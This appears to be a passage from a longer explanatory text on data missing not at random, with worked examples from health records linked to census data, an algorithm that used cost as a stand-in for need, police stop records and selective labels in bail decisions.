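Selective coding can mislead a researcher even if every code is accurate. Suppose 100 patients are tired, and 20 of them have a thyroid disease. Doctors record a code for tiredness in 16 of those 20, because it fits the diagnosis, but in only 16 of the other 80. Half of the 32 patients coded as tired have the disease, so tiredness appears to carry a 50% risk when the true figure is 20%. The missing codes may not show up as empty cells, because a patient without a code for tiredness looks the same in the database as a patient who wasn't tired. An audit of the patients' ages and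 sexes would not detect the error.

Kostopoulou and colleagues argue that the view that a short note focused on the diagnosis is more useful to the next doctor assumes the diagnosis is right. They cite an estimate that diagnostic errors affect one in 20 outpatients in the United States. When the diagnosis is wrong, another doctor would need the facts that don't fit it to correct it.

### Record systems in recent use

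The effect of a record system is harder to isolate in a working hospital. McErlean, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of MiADE*, studied software at a major London hospital that reads a clinician's note and suggests diagnosis codes. They estimated that clinicians recorded 23.7% more diagnoses per outpatient visit after its introduction, and found no improvement for inpatients. But their figures give reason to doubt that the software caused the increase. The average rose from 0.81 to 1.03 diagnoses per visit among the 14 outpatient clinicians who used it, and by almost the same amount, from 0.59 to 0.81, among the 26 who had access but didn't use it.

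The hospital study also shows how designers choose what a tool helps people record. Early on, clinicians accepted only 22% of the software's suggestions. The team then removed symptoms from the suggestions and kept only diagnoses that appeared under a relevant heading in the note, and acceptance rose to 77%. The suggestions became more useful to clinicians, but the software no longer prompted them to code symptoms.

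AI scribes listen to a consultation and write the note, selecting what to keep. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues (2026) used one to write notes from recordings of Yale medical students interviewing an actor. Only 8 of the 47 notes they reviewed gave the duration of the symptoms in the section on the main complaint, though it may have appeared elsewhere. Of the 47 students who compared the program's note with their own, 26 agreed that the program's note had left out important details. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, two scribes recorded the same consultations with actors at the same time, so any difference between their notes had to come from the software.

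Researchers can also record real consultations. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared recordings of 49 visits to clinics for US veterans with the notes clinicians wrote afterwards. Thirty-one of the notes accurately reflected the problems patients had raised, and most notes left something out. Recordings of real patients are more realistic than studies with actors, but they contain only what people said, while an actor's script also includes what the patient would have said if the doctor had asked.

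### Hiding labels from a complete dataset

An experiment that hid labels from a complete dataset gave a more reassuring result. It concerned a fairness audit, which compares several ways of training a model and recommends one that treats groups similarly without losing too much accuracy. Some training methods require people's race and sex, which institutions often have for only some people in their data.

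In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Yash Vardhan Tomar took US census survey data with complete race and sex labels and hid some of them from the training methods. Tomar then used the audit to choose among five methods on four prediction tasks, including income and employment. In some runs, Tomar hid labels at random. In others, people in the largest group by race and sex kept their labels four times as often as everyone else. The missing labels in these runs were MNAR, because people's race and sex affected whether their labels were hidden.

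Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons. When Tomar reran the audit with every label present and changed only the random seed, the recommendation differed more often, in 53.8% of comparisons.

| Share of labels kept | Recommendation changed, labels hidden by chance | Recommendation changed, labels hidden unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29.5% | 36.5% |
| 20% | 38.2% | 43.2% |
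| 10% | 42.2% | 44.6% |

Hiding labels unevenly changed the recommendation more often than hiding them by chance, but less often than a plain rerun did. The rate exceeded the rerun rate only when no labels remained, at 60.2%. Without labels, two of the five methods produce exactly the same model as ordinary training, so the audit's recommendation among the three identical models depended on alphabetical order. When Tomar counted them as one method, the rate fell to 43.7%.

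This is good evidence against blaming missing labels whenever an audit's recommendation changes. It is much weaker evidence that an auditor can do an audit without the labels, because Tomar hid them only from the training methods. The evaluation used everyone's true race and sex to measure how each model treated each group and to choose among them. An auditor whose records lack those labels can calculate these figures only for people whose labels are known, if at all.

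The comparison with reruns has weaknesses. A rerun also drew a new sample of rows, whereas hiding labels left the rows unchanged. Tomar acknowledges that reruns on the same rows would vary less, and that some of the hidden-label results might then exceed them. The comparison also depends on how many methods the audit can choose from. With only three, keeping 10% of the labels unevenly changed the recommendation in 41.4% of cases, slightly more than the 39.8% for reruns. Finally, a count of changes does not show their direction. Variation between reruns may average out over many audits, but the harm from missing labels would not if they repeatedly favoured methods that were worse for small groups.

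### Facts that nobody put into the experiment

Of these studies, only the one with random songs measured a mechanism operating in a real service. Tomar invented the pattern of hidden labels, so that study can show what such a pattern would do but not whether real institutions lose labels that way. The scripts are an intermediate case, because real doctors decided what to write about invented patients. Even a measured mechanism may not apply elsewhere. Marlin and colleagues expect the form of the bias to depend on what each service gives people a reason to rate, so LaunchCast's five probabilities would be a poor guide to a shop whose customers write reviews mainly to complain.

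Each experiment could also reveal gaps only in the fields its designers had included. Marlin and Zemel note that the Yahoo data contain no details about the listeners or songs that might explain why some ratings are missing. Researchers could count the scripted symptoms that a doctor's record omitted, but they could not have counted an omitted housing problem unless the script included one. Tomar could hide race and sex because the census survey collected them.

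Random sampling, as a remedy, has the same limit. If the benefits office visited a random sample of its claimants, it would learn about unstable housing only if the visitors asked about it or gave people a chance to bring it up.

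## Health records linked to a second source

A fact missing from one institution's files sometimes exists in another's. Record linkage means finding the same person in two datasets and joining their records. If the benefits office could match its 1,000 claimants to a housing register, it would gain the housing data it lacks and could correct its estimate of need.

A second source can fill in values missing from health records and show which patients were missing them. It can also contradict entries that looked complete. Researchers who use clinic records to compare the health of whole groups have found it useful for both purposes.

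### Race in clinic records and in the census

Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, linked the records of 1,290 US primary care practices to the answers patients' households had given the Census Bureau. The clinic records run from 2010 to 2021, and the answers come from the last three censuses and the American Community Survey.

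The Census Bureau's matching system compared details such as Social Security number, name, date of birth, sex and address. It looked for an exact match first, then a probable one if there was no exact match, and replaced each person's identifying details with an anonymous code. The system did not use race, so it could not create agreement on race between the two sources. It assigned a code to 97.7% of eligible patients. Of those, 93.9% had a usable race or ethnicity answer in the census data, which left 5.86 million people to study.

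The clinics had no race or ethnicity on record for 19.3% of these patients, or 1.13 million people. The clinic records alone were enough to count the missing entries, but the census answers were needed to identify which groups they belonged to. The information was missing for 17.7% of White patients, 35.2% of Asian patients and 39.1% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. The data were therefore not missing completely at random. They were missing not at random unless other recorded facts, such as which practice a patient attended, account for the difference.

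Where both sources had an answer, the answers differed for 378,060 people, or 8.0%. Two thirds of these people were listed as White in the clinic records, but only 15% were in the census data. As a result, the patients looked less diverse in the clinic records (21.9% not White) than in the census data (27.4%).

Practices with few blanks did not have significantly fewer mismatches, so these data do not support treating a nearly full race column as a sign of accuracy.

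### Why one group's diabetes rate rose by 24%

Ouyang and colleagues then calculated how common 50 diagnoses and other health events were in each group, once with the clinics' race data and once with the census data. The estimated differences between groups changed for all 50. The largest increase was in type 2 diabetes among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, from 13.7% with the clinics' data to 17.0% with the census data, a relative rise of 24%. The rate among White patients fell from 12.4% to 11.5%. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from 1.4 points to 5.5, and the smaller gap could have been due to chance. Rhinitis among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients fell by 4.8 points, and hypertension among Hispanic patients fell by nearly 4.

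One might guess that the blanks had been hiding Pacific Islanders with diabetes. The published counts point to a different cause.

| How the two sources classed the patient | Patients | Counted as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander with clinic data | Counted with census data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander in both | 2,340 | Yes | Yes |
| In clinic data only; another group in census data | 10,380 | Yes | No |
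| In census data only; blank in clinic data | 2,640 | No | Yes |
| In census data only; another group in clinic data | 1,780 | No | Yes |

Clinics classed 12,720 patients as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, but fewer than one in five (2,340) had the same classification in the census data. More than 20% of those 2,340 had diabetes. The rate was lower among the patients on whom the sources disagreed, which brought the clinic figure down. The census-based estimate was higher because people moved between categories. Filling in the blanks partly offset that rise, because the rate among patients with no race on record was 13.0%. The blanks mattered more for White patients, among whom only 7.1% of those with no race on record had diabetes, so adding them lowered the White rate.

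An auditor comparing group shares would have wrongly concluded that the clinics had too many Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, although this was the group whose race was most often left blank. They were about 0.12% of the linked patients by their census answers, but 0.27% of the patients with a race in the clinic records. Some of the 10,380 may be people of mixed ancestry, whom the study's census categories count as multiracial.

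### Forms without an ethnicity option

Some mismatches seem to come from the forms practices use to record race and ethnicity. The clinic records list 135,810 people as non-Hispanic whom the census data list as Hispanic, and ten of the 1,290 practices supplied 28.4% of them. Another 125,350 people have one race in the clinic records and several in the census data. Of these, 85.8% came from practices that had over 1,000 patients but recorded none as multiracial. A practice that large is very unlikely to have no multiracial patients.

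Ouyang and colleagues suspect that some forms had no option for Hispanic ethnicity and that others let patients choose only one race. If a form asks only about race, a Hispanic patient who ticks "White" can be recorded as non-Hispanic White. Counting blank fields will not reveal this error.

The researchers call this evidence suggestive. Their data-use terms limited what they could investigate about individual practices, and the records don't show whether patients or staff filled in the answers. A receptionist who guessed patients' race from their appearance could produce a similar pattern. For most multiracial patients, the single race on the clinic's record was one of those they had reported to the census. Counting these partial matches as agreement lowers the overall mismatch from 8.0% to 5.4%.

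Forms differ between institutions. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) cites a study of 56 US health care institutions that used ten schemes for recording race and ethnicity. Many answers were missing, especially for Hispanic patients.

A practice can check for this fault without access to census answers. Ouyang and colleagues suggest comparing its records with estimates based on patients' surnames and addresses. If the estimates imply hundreds of Hispanic patients and the practice has recorded none, the practice should check its form.

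### Answers that arrive late

A later version of the same file can also serve as the second source. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) used data from the same registry of primary care practices, which keeps a dated copy of every change. They studied 5.3 million adults whose race eventually appeared in the registry. For over 73% of them it appeared late, and for more than half the delay was at least 60 days. The dates show when the registry received the information, so a delay may mean that the data transferred slowly or that staff had not yet asked about race.

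Gosciak and colleagues reconstructed the figures an analyst could have produced immediately after the first quarter of 2018, when only 59% of the 1.8 million patients in the comparison had a race on record. They then recalculated those figures with everyone's race known. The early figures understated the share of Hispanic patients who had taken a standard blood test for diabetes by 5.6 percentage points. In Arkansas, the early figures showed almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, when the real gap was over 5 points. Errors were worst in the estimates for individual practices, 13.4% of which were off by more than 10 points. Estimating the missing race from names and addresses did not reliably improve the figures.

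Patients whose race was recorded late were older, sicker and more frequent visitors than the rest. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, White patients whose race was never recorded in their health records had an unusually low rate of diabetes. A plausible explanation is that people who visit a clinic often are eventually asked their race, while people who rarely visit have few diagnoses and few chances to be asked. If so, an analyst who assumed that patients whose race is never recorded resemble those whose race is recorded late could adjust an estimate in the wrong direction.

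### Selecting patients with "complete" records

Many researchers deal with blanks by keeping only the patients who have enough data. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are seriously ill. A researcher keeps everyone with at least one laboratory result, which 90% of the seriously ill patients have but only 30% of the others. That leaves 180 seriously ill patients and 240 others, raising the seriously ill patients' share of the data from 20% to 43%. Everyone in the new dataset has a laboratory result, so a later user would see no blanks suggesting that patients had been left out. In *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, Perets, Stagno and colleagues (2024) use the term "informative presence bias" for distortions that arise because sicker people have more data on record.

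To measure this effect, researchers need to know how ill patients are without relying on how much data their records contain. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) used the class that an anaesthetist assigns to each patient before a procedure. The anaesthetist bases it on an examination, information from relatives and other doctors, and the hospital's file. Class 1 means healthy, and class 4 means a severe illness that constantly threatens the patient's life. The researchers took 10,000 patients in classes 1 to 4 at three New York hospitals and counted the days in the previous year on which each had a laboratory result or a medication order.

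After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission, patients in class 4 had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1, and 6.85 times as many with medication orders. The unadjusted averages for laboratory results were closer, at 9.4 days for class 4 and 2.9 for class 1. Childbirth may explain part of the difference, since nearly a fifth of the sample had a diagnosis related to pregnancy, and these patients had many tests. Requiring both kinds of data would have excluded more than half the sample, because 54% of patients had no medication orders.

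People can also have sparse records because they have trouble getting care. In *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025) applied 19 filters, one at a time, to four datasets covering almost 12 million people. Some filters required an address, a diagnosis or a medication. Others required a minimum period of observation, from one week to six years.

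At Cedars-Sinai, a large hospital in Los Angeles, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of White patients. Patients of unknown race, who made up 36% of the total, were removed at the highest rate. Requiring a medication kept 33% of all patients, and requiring six years of observation kept 18%. The pattern differed at Columbia University's medical centre in New York. Among patients of known race, 18 filters removed American Indians and Alaska Natives at the highest rate. Ten of the filters removed a larger share of non-Hispanic patients than of any other ethnic group.

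The filters changed the racial make-up least in All of Us, a US research programme that recruits volunteers from groups medical research has often neglected. But fewer than 2% of its participants met a requirement of even one week of observation, so the dataset was far from complete by that standard. Acitores Cortina and colleagues nevertheless take the small change in racial make-up as evidence that a dataset can be both diverse and complete.

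They recommend that researchers publish the size of each racial and ethnic group before and after filtering. Those counts would have revealed the loss of Black patients at Cedars-Sinai, but not the effect that Rusanov and colleagues measured, because a filter can remove the same share of every racial group and still keep mostly the sickest members of each. The study also did not test how much filtering alters a medical finding, such as the estimated risk of a disease.

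### Cost as a stand-in for need

When a dataset lacks the field a decision requires, its users may substitute another. American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use software to find the patients with the greatest needs. Insurance claims have no column for need, so one widely used program instead predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year. By industry estimates, tools of this type sorted about 200 million people a year.

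In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (October 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues measured the effect of this substitution at one large academic hospital. They linked the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to the patients' costs, diagnoses and test results. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

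The cause was a gap between needing care and receiving it. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than White patients' care. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination by doctors and distrust of them, but could not separate their effects. Whatever the reasons, a program that predicts costs accurately will score Black patients lower than equally ill White patients.

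The problem appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with illness. This dataset would have passed a check of group shares. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the sample and 19.2% of the people enrolled in the programme, so they seemed to be getting more than their share of help. The predictions would have passed a check too, because at the median score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. The scoring software also did not use race as an input.

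They then simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The true disparity may be larger, because a chronic illness counts only once a doctor has diagnosed it, and the Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than the White patients.

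Changing the target of the prediction removed much of the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data and compared the patients in the top 3% of scores from each. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The illness model's top group accounted for a smaller share of all costs than the cost model's (12.1% compared with 16.5%), but a larger share of the illness.

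The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. In a trial, a new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the company planned to build on this result in later versions. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* has since used the case to study how the choice of input fields affects such tools.

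### Satellite images as an outside source

Linking people's records requires identifying details, but a village can be linked to a satellite image by its coordinates alone. Public archives of these images cover almost the whole world. In *Remote Auditing*, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) use them to check field experiments, including which places entered a study and which have missing data.

To test for missing data, they take an image of each village from before the experiment and convert it into a list of numbers that summarise visible features such as roads, roofs and vegetation. They train a model on some villages to predict whether a given value is on record, then apply it to the others. Let R be 1 if a village's value is on record and 0 if it is missing, p the model's predicted chance that it is on record, and r the overall share on record. The model's score is

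gain = Σ [R log p + (1 − R) log(1 − p)] − Σ [R log r + (1 − R) log(1 − r)]

Suppose 80% of villages have the value, and the model gives one village a 40% chance of having it. If the value is missing, the village adds log(0.6) − log(0.2), or about 1.1, to the gain. If the value is present, the village adds log(0.4) − log(0.8), or about −0.7. The researchers then shuffle the labels many times to see how large a gain chance would produce. To test which villages entered the study, they replace R with an indicator of whether each village took part.

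Researchers used images from before 2008 to examine a well-known Ugandan experiment in which a lottery decided which groups of young adults received cash grants. The images did not predict who won, so the lottery looked fair. But they sharply distinguished the participating villages from the rest of the country. They also predicted which villages had missing data, so the values were probably not missing completely at random. Analysts can use the visible features for weighting, but they cannot tell from images whether the gaps also depend on the missing values themselves.

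Jerzak and Daoud regard the results on participation and missing data as warnings, not formal tests. Researchers can calculate how surprising the result of a lottery is because they know the odds, but nobody has written down the rule by which villages join a study or lose data. The method also finds only what leaves a visible trace, so it might detect officials favouring villages with good roads but miss officials favouring their political allies. An image of a village also cannot show which of its households declined to answer.

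### Limits of linkage

Linkage also excluded about 8% of the eligible patients in the US study, because they had no match or no usable census answer. An earlier check on part of the same registry found little racial difference in who received a code, but it relied on the race data in the clinic records, and the accuracy of that data was in doubt.

*Improving our understanding of the social determinants of mental health* describes linking the records of a large English mental health provider to the 2011 census. Only 50.4% of the records matched, and match rates were lowest among young adults, people in deprived areas and ethnic minorities. Weighting the matched patients to allow for such differences barely changed the estimates of mortality, but this is reassuring only if the unmatched people's data are missing at random.

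Asking patients for permission to link their records creates another gap. Wagaw, Okoro and colleagues (2018) surveyed 527 patients at two Chicago health centres for *Linking Data From Health Surveys and Electronic Health Records*, and 251 agreed to have their answers linked to their medical records. Those who agreed were older and more likely to report fair or poor health. The US census linkage avoided this problem because it did not seek individual consent. It relied on a federal law that authorises the Census Bureau to link records for statistical purposes. To protect patients, the researchers worked with coded records inside the Bureau's secure system, and the Bureau added random noise to the published counts. These safeguards also make it hard for outsiders to repeat the work.

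The second source has errors of its own. Ouyang and colleagues compared the answers of 270,230 people who appeared in both the 2020 census and a recent American Community Survey, which asked similar questions. Race or ethnicity differed for 5.1% of them, and for 7.2% of people who appeared in more than one census. Answers can differ because one member of a household answers for everyone, the wording of the questions has changed, and some people change how they identify. Ouyang and colleagues therefore do not treat the census answers as the truth. They consider the possibility that about 5 points of the 8% mismatch reflect this ordinary variation and about 3 points reflect clinics' procedures, but warn that the two sets of mismatches may have little in common.

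Finally, some facts are in neither source. Ouyang and colleagues caution that their rates reflect who seeks care more than who is ill. A man with undiagnosed diabetes and no doctor has no row in the clinic records, and the census form did not ask about diabetes. If he was staying with a friend who left him off the form, he has no row in the census either, and even a perfect match between the two files would not show that he was missing.

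## Police and court records that contain only the cases officials acted on

Officials' decisions determine what police and court records contain. An officer who sees someone and lets them walk on usually writes nothing down, and a court can't learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers who use these records to study officials' decisions therefore work with data that the same decisions have filtered.

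### How stop records can reverse a disparity

*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) examines how this filtering affects studies of racial bias in the use of force. Police files omit civilians whom officers saw but did not stop. If officers stop White people only for serious matters but stop Black people for minor ones too, the recorded stops of White people will involve more serious conduct on average. Since officers use force more often in serious incidents, comparing how often they used force in recorded stops can hide bias against Black people.

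An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Police have 1,000 encounters with members of group A and 1,000 with members of group B. In each group, 100 encounters are serious. Police make a stop in all of these and use force in 20% of them. The other 900 encounters are minor. In group A, police stop 400 of the people in minor encounters and use force on 5% of those stopped. In group B, they stop 100 and use force on 2% of those stopped.

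| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious stops | 100 | 100 |
| Minor stops | 400 | 100 |
| Uses of force | 20 + 20 = 40 | 20 + 2 = 22 |
| Force per stop | 8% | 11% |
| Force per encounter | 4.0% | 2.2% |

An encounter with someone in group A is almost twice as likely to end in force as one with someone in group B, but an analyst with only the stop records would conclude that police treat group B more harshly. The rate of force per stop is higher for group B because half of its stops were serious, compared with a fifth of group A's.

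An audit would show that group A accounts for 71% of the stops but only half of the encounters. Weighting the groups equally would not help, because their rates would still be 8% and 11%.

Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026), in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, point out that analysts normally know how many people are missing from a dataset but not their outcomes. For encounters missing from police stop records, analysts know the outcome, since police don't use force on people they don't stop, but they don't know how many such encounters there were.

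### The New York reanalysis

Knox and colleagues applied this argument to about 5 million pedestrian stops that New York police recorded between 2003 and 2013. The economist Roland Fryer had used the same data in a 2019 study comparing police use of force across racial groups. To study severe force, Fryer dropped every stop in which officers used only lesser force, which removed 99.8% of the stops involving force from his analysis of batons and pepper spray. Knox and colleagues restored these stops before addressing the encounters that police never recorded.

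Their correction depends on ρ, the share of recorded stops of minority civilians that police would not have made if the person had been White. For the minority civilians in the file,

extra force due to race = (minority rate − White rate) + ρ × White rate

where both rates are per stop. The first part is the naive estimate, which assumes that police are unbiased in choosing whom to stop. The second part allows for people who, had they been White, would have walked on without any risk of force.

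If the two groups' encounters in the invented example are alike, and police would stop a member of group A wherever they would stop a member of group B, then 300 of group A's 500 stops happened only because of the person's group, so ρ is 60%. The naive estimate is 8% − 11% = −3 points, and the corrected one is −3 + 0.6 × 11 = 3.6 points. Over 500 stops, 3.6 points is 18 of the 40 uses of force against group A. The corrected estimate turns positive when ρ passes 27%.

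Stop records can't determine ρ because, as Knox and colleagues note, any value from zero up to, but not including, 100% could have produced the same records. They took their values from two earlier studies. One compared stops with each group's previous arrests, and its results imply that bias accounted for 32% of stops of Black people and 35% of stops of Hispanic people. The other found that stops of White people turned up evidence of the suspected crime more often than stops of Black people in similar situations, which implies that at least 34% of stops of Black people were discriminatory. Knox and colleagues regard these values as conservative and find their agreement somewhat reassuring. However, both studies used the same police department's stop records, so they could share some errors.

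Police used force on Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times in the period. The naive method attributes about 10% of these cases (about 75,000) to race, and the corrected method attributes 39% (about 307,000).

These figures cover minority civilians whom police stopped. Even if ρ is known, the average effect of race across all recorded stops, including those of White people, can only be narrowed to a range, much like the worst-case bounds for the benefits office. The table shows the lower end of that range.

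| Extra uses of force per 1,000 stops | Naive estimate | Corrected lower bound, with ρ at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Handcuffing or more severe force, Black civilians | 3.9 | 15.5 |
| Handcuffing or more severe force, Hispanic civilians | 0.4 | 13.0 |
| Pushing to a wall or more severe force, Hispanic civilians | 2.4 | 22 |

Two of these entries reflect corrections to the original article. The article gave the last figure as 26, which *Erratum* (2020) changed to 22. It also said the bounds for Black civilians assumed a ρ of 32%, but *Corrigendum* (2026) explains that a coding error had set ρ to 35%. The gap between the naive estimate and the lower bound is proportional to ρ, so using 32% would reduce the 15.5 to roughly 14.5. Neither correction affects the main conclusion.

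The bounds also rest on four assumptions:

- Police record every encounter in which they use force.
- They never stop a White person in circumstances where they would let a minority person go.
- They are at least as likely to use force in encounters where they would stop anyone as in those where the decision depends on race.
- Among encounters with the same recorded circumstances, the civilian's race is as good as random.

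Knox and colleagues accept that the last assumption cannot be tested with police data, and that without that assumption the range would be too wide to be informative.

### Whether stopped people can be compared with each other

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) defend a narrower use of such records. Their main example is a prosecutor deciding whether to charge people police have already arrested. If an experiment randomly described each arrested person as Black or White in the case file, any difference in charging rates would be the effect of perceived race on the prosecutor's decisions, however biased the arrests had been.

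Researchers can answer the same question with ordinary records if a condition called subset ignorability holds. The condition is that, among arrested people with the same recorded facts, the prosecutor would charge Black and White defendants at equal rates if he believed they were all of one race. Any difference in charging between these defendants then comes from perceived race. The comparison does not show whether police would have arrested a defendant if he had been of another race.

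Suppose the police file in the invented example records whether each incident was serious. An analyst who compared stops of the same severity would find no difference in serious stops (20% for both groups) and a 3-point difference in minor ones (5% and 2%). This comparison would reveal the bias that the overall rates concealed. But police stopped only 100 of group B's 900 minor encounters. If they picked the most suspicious people in group B and were less selective in group A, the two groups' minor stops are not comparable, and 3 points is probably too low.

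Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) make essentially this reply in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*. Suppose police stop minority civilians for jaywalking or assault but White civilians only for assault. Even if the race of the person in each encounter were random, subset ignorability would hold only if officers were equally violent towards jaywalkers and people committing assault. If race is related to other unrecorded facts, the condition holds only if the resulting bias exactly cancels the bias from selective stopping. Knox and colleagues see no reason to expect this and prefer to report bounds.

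Their objection is convincing for police stops, because an officer's suspicion affects both the stop and the use of force, and the file seldom records it. It is weaker when a prosecutor sees only a written file that the analyst can also read, because the analyst can then compare cases that looked alike to the prosecutor. But if police had described Black suspects' behaviour as more threatening, the analyst would be treating those descriptions as facts.

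### Estimating the risk across all encounters

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021), in *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing*, ask how many times more likely an encounter is to end in force if the civilian is Black instead of White. They call this the causal risk ratio and calculate it as

(force per Black stop ÷ force per White stop) × (odds that a stopped person is Black ÷ odds that an encountered person is Black)

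where the odds are the number of Black people divided by the number of White people. For groups A and B, this gives (8 ÷ 11) × (2.5 ÷ 1), or about 1.8, which matches the true ratio of 4.0% to 2.2%. The method needs the racial make-up of encounters but not their total number. It also drops two of the assumptions behind the bounds, that police never stop only White people and that force is at least as likely in encounters where they would stop anyone.

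In the New York stop records, officers used force 1.29 times as often in stops of Black people as in stops of White people. After adjustment, Zhao and colleagues estimated a causal risk ratio of 13.6 using a census survey of people in the New York metropolitan area, and 32.3 using a national survey about contact with the police. Neither survey records whom officers saw. If a group made up 25% of residents but half of the people officers encountered, using its share of residents instead of its share of encounters would triple the estimated ratio.

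The researchers tried to reduce this problem by comparing people within police precincts, but an area's residents can differ greatly from the people police meet there. The Central Park precinct, for example, has only 25 recorded residents. The adjusted ratios are therefore more reliable for showing that the naive figure is too low than for estimating the true ratio. Zhao and colleagues add that 1.29 is a lower bound if police, on average, discriminate against Black people when choosing whom to stop.

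They also warn against using the effect among stopped people to infer the effect across all encounters. The two effects can have opposite signs even when police are, on average, biased in the same direction in stopping people and in using force. In their simple model, this requires police to make some stops that they would make only if the person were White. Knox and colleagues assume that police never make such stops.

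### When officers meet different people

Leavitt and colleagues examine the assumption that the civilian's race is as good as random among encounters in the same recorded circumstances. This assumption could fail even if no officer treats people differently by race. Suppose two officers in the same precinct each have 100 encounters, and each is equally likely to use force on minority and White civilians. The first officer uses force in 10% of encounters and patrols streets where 60 of the 100 civilians she meets belong to a minority. The second uses force in 2% of encounters and meets 40 minority civilians. Together, they use force on 6.8% of the minority civilians and 5.2% of the White ones.

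The researchers asked how large such differences would have to be to undermine the evidence of discrimination in New York. They took stops of males aged 17 to 26 and grouped them by place, time and other circumstances. For each assumed level of bias in stopping, they added the implied number of missing encounters with White civilians, none involving force. In the invented example, this means adding 300 rows to group B, which lowers its rate from 11% (22 in 200) to 4.4% (22 in 500). They then let the odds of meeting a minority civilian vary between encounters in the same group.

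If police were unbiased in their stops, the evidence of discrimination in force would lose statistical significance once the odds of involving a minority civilian differed between encounters by a factor of about 1.06. If at least 34% of the encounters that could lead to a stop depended on race, the factor would rise to 1.33. That is still a small difference, equivalent to one encounter having a 50% chance of involving a minority civilian and another having a 57% chance.

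Census data show that about 77% of the encounters were in patrol areas where the racial make-up of neighbouring blocks varied enough to make differences of this size possible. It is unknown whether officers' movements actually produce such differences. The stop records provide little evidence because about 34% of them lack the patrol sector and 80% lack the smaller beat.

Leavitt and colleagues stress that a loss of statistical significance is not evidence that discrimination is absent. Even when the factor exceeds 1.33, most values compatible with the data still indicate more force against minority civilians. The analysis shows how much the evidence of discrimination depends on an assumption about whom officers meet.

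### Learning about people whom police did not stop

More information about unrecorded encounters would help settle the dispute. Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025) use differences between officers to estimate who was never recorded. In a simple case, two officers alternate shifts on the same road and so see similar drivers. If one stops 80 speeding drivers from group A and 40 from group B, while the other stops 80 from group A and 100 from group B, the first officer probably let at least 60 speeding drivers from group B go. Analysts can't count the drivers whom neither officer would stop without assuming that they follow the same pattern.

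Knox and colleagues suggest collecting the missing rows directly. Highway cameras already photograph passing cars, so researchers could take a random sample of the pictures and match the number plates to police records. Cars with no matching record would count as encounters without a stop. The pictures and plates would also provide much of what an officer could see, such as the driver's apparent race and the car's condition and speed. However, a sample would include few shootings because shootings are rare.

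Since July 2024, a New York City law has required police to report lower-level encounters, including those at the lowest level, requests for information, which require no suspicion of a crime. Officers classed 98% of the encounters they documented in the first year at the lowest level, according to the Legal Defense Fund's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data*. Public figures would have omitted all of these before the change. The Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation that supported the law, notes that the data depend on officers reporting their own conduct accurately. The data still exclude people whom an officer sees but doesn't approach.

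### Selective labels in bail decisions

A judge may have to decide whether to release a defendant until trial. The court can later check whether a released defendant was arrested again, but nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In machine learning, this is called the selective labels problem because a decision-maker selects which cases get a label, the outcome a model learns to predict.

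The labels are probably missing not at random, because judges try to jail the people they think most likely to reoffend and may use information that the file lacks. Suppose a judge releases young defendants only if a relative comes to court, and nobody records who came. The young defendants with known outcomes will be those with family support. A model trained on them could wrongly predict that young defendants in general are safe to release.

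Some courts assign cases more or less by chance, so each judge sees similar defendants. Researchers can use differences between those judges' decisions to recover some of the missing information.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 600 | 900 |
| Released and reoffended | 60 (10%) | 162 (18%) |
| Jailed, so outcome unknown | 400 | 100 |

Based on the strict judge's records alone, between 6% and 46% of defendants would reoffend if all were released. The lenient judge's records narrow this range to 16.2%–26.2%. The narrower range applies to both caseloads because they differ only by chance.

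If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, then the 300 extra people released account for the 102 extra offences, a rate of 34%. This is an estimate of the offence rate for three quarters of the people the strict judge jails, whose outcomes she never observes.

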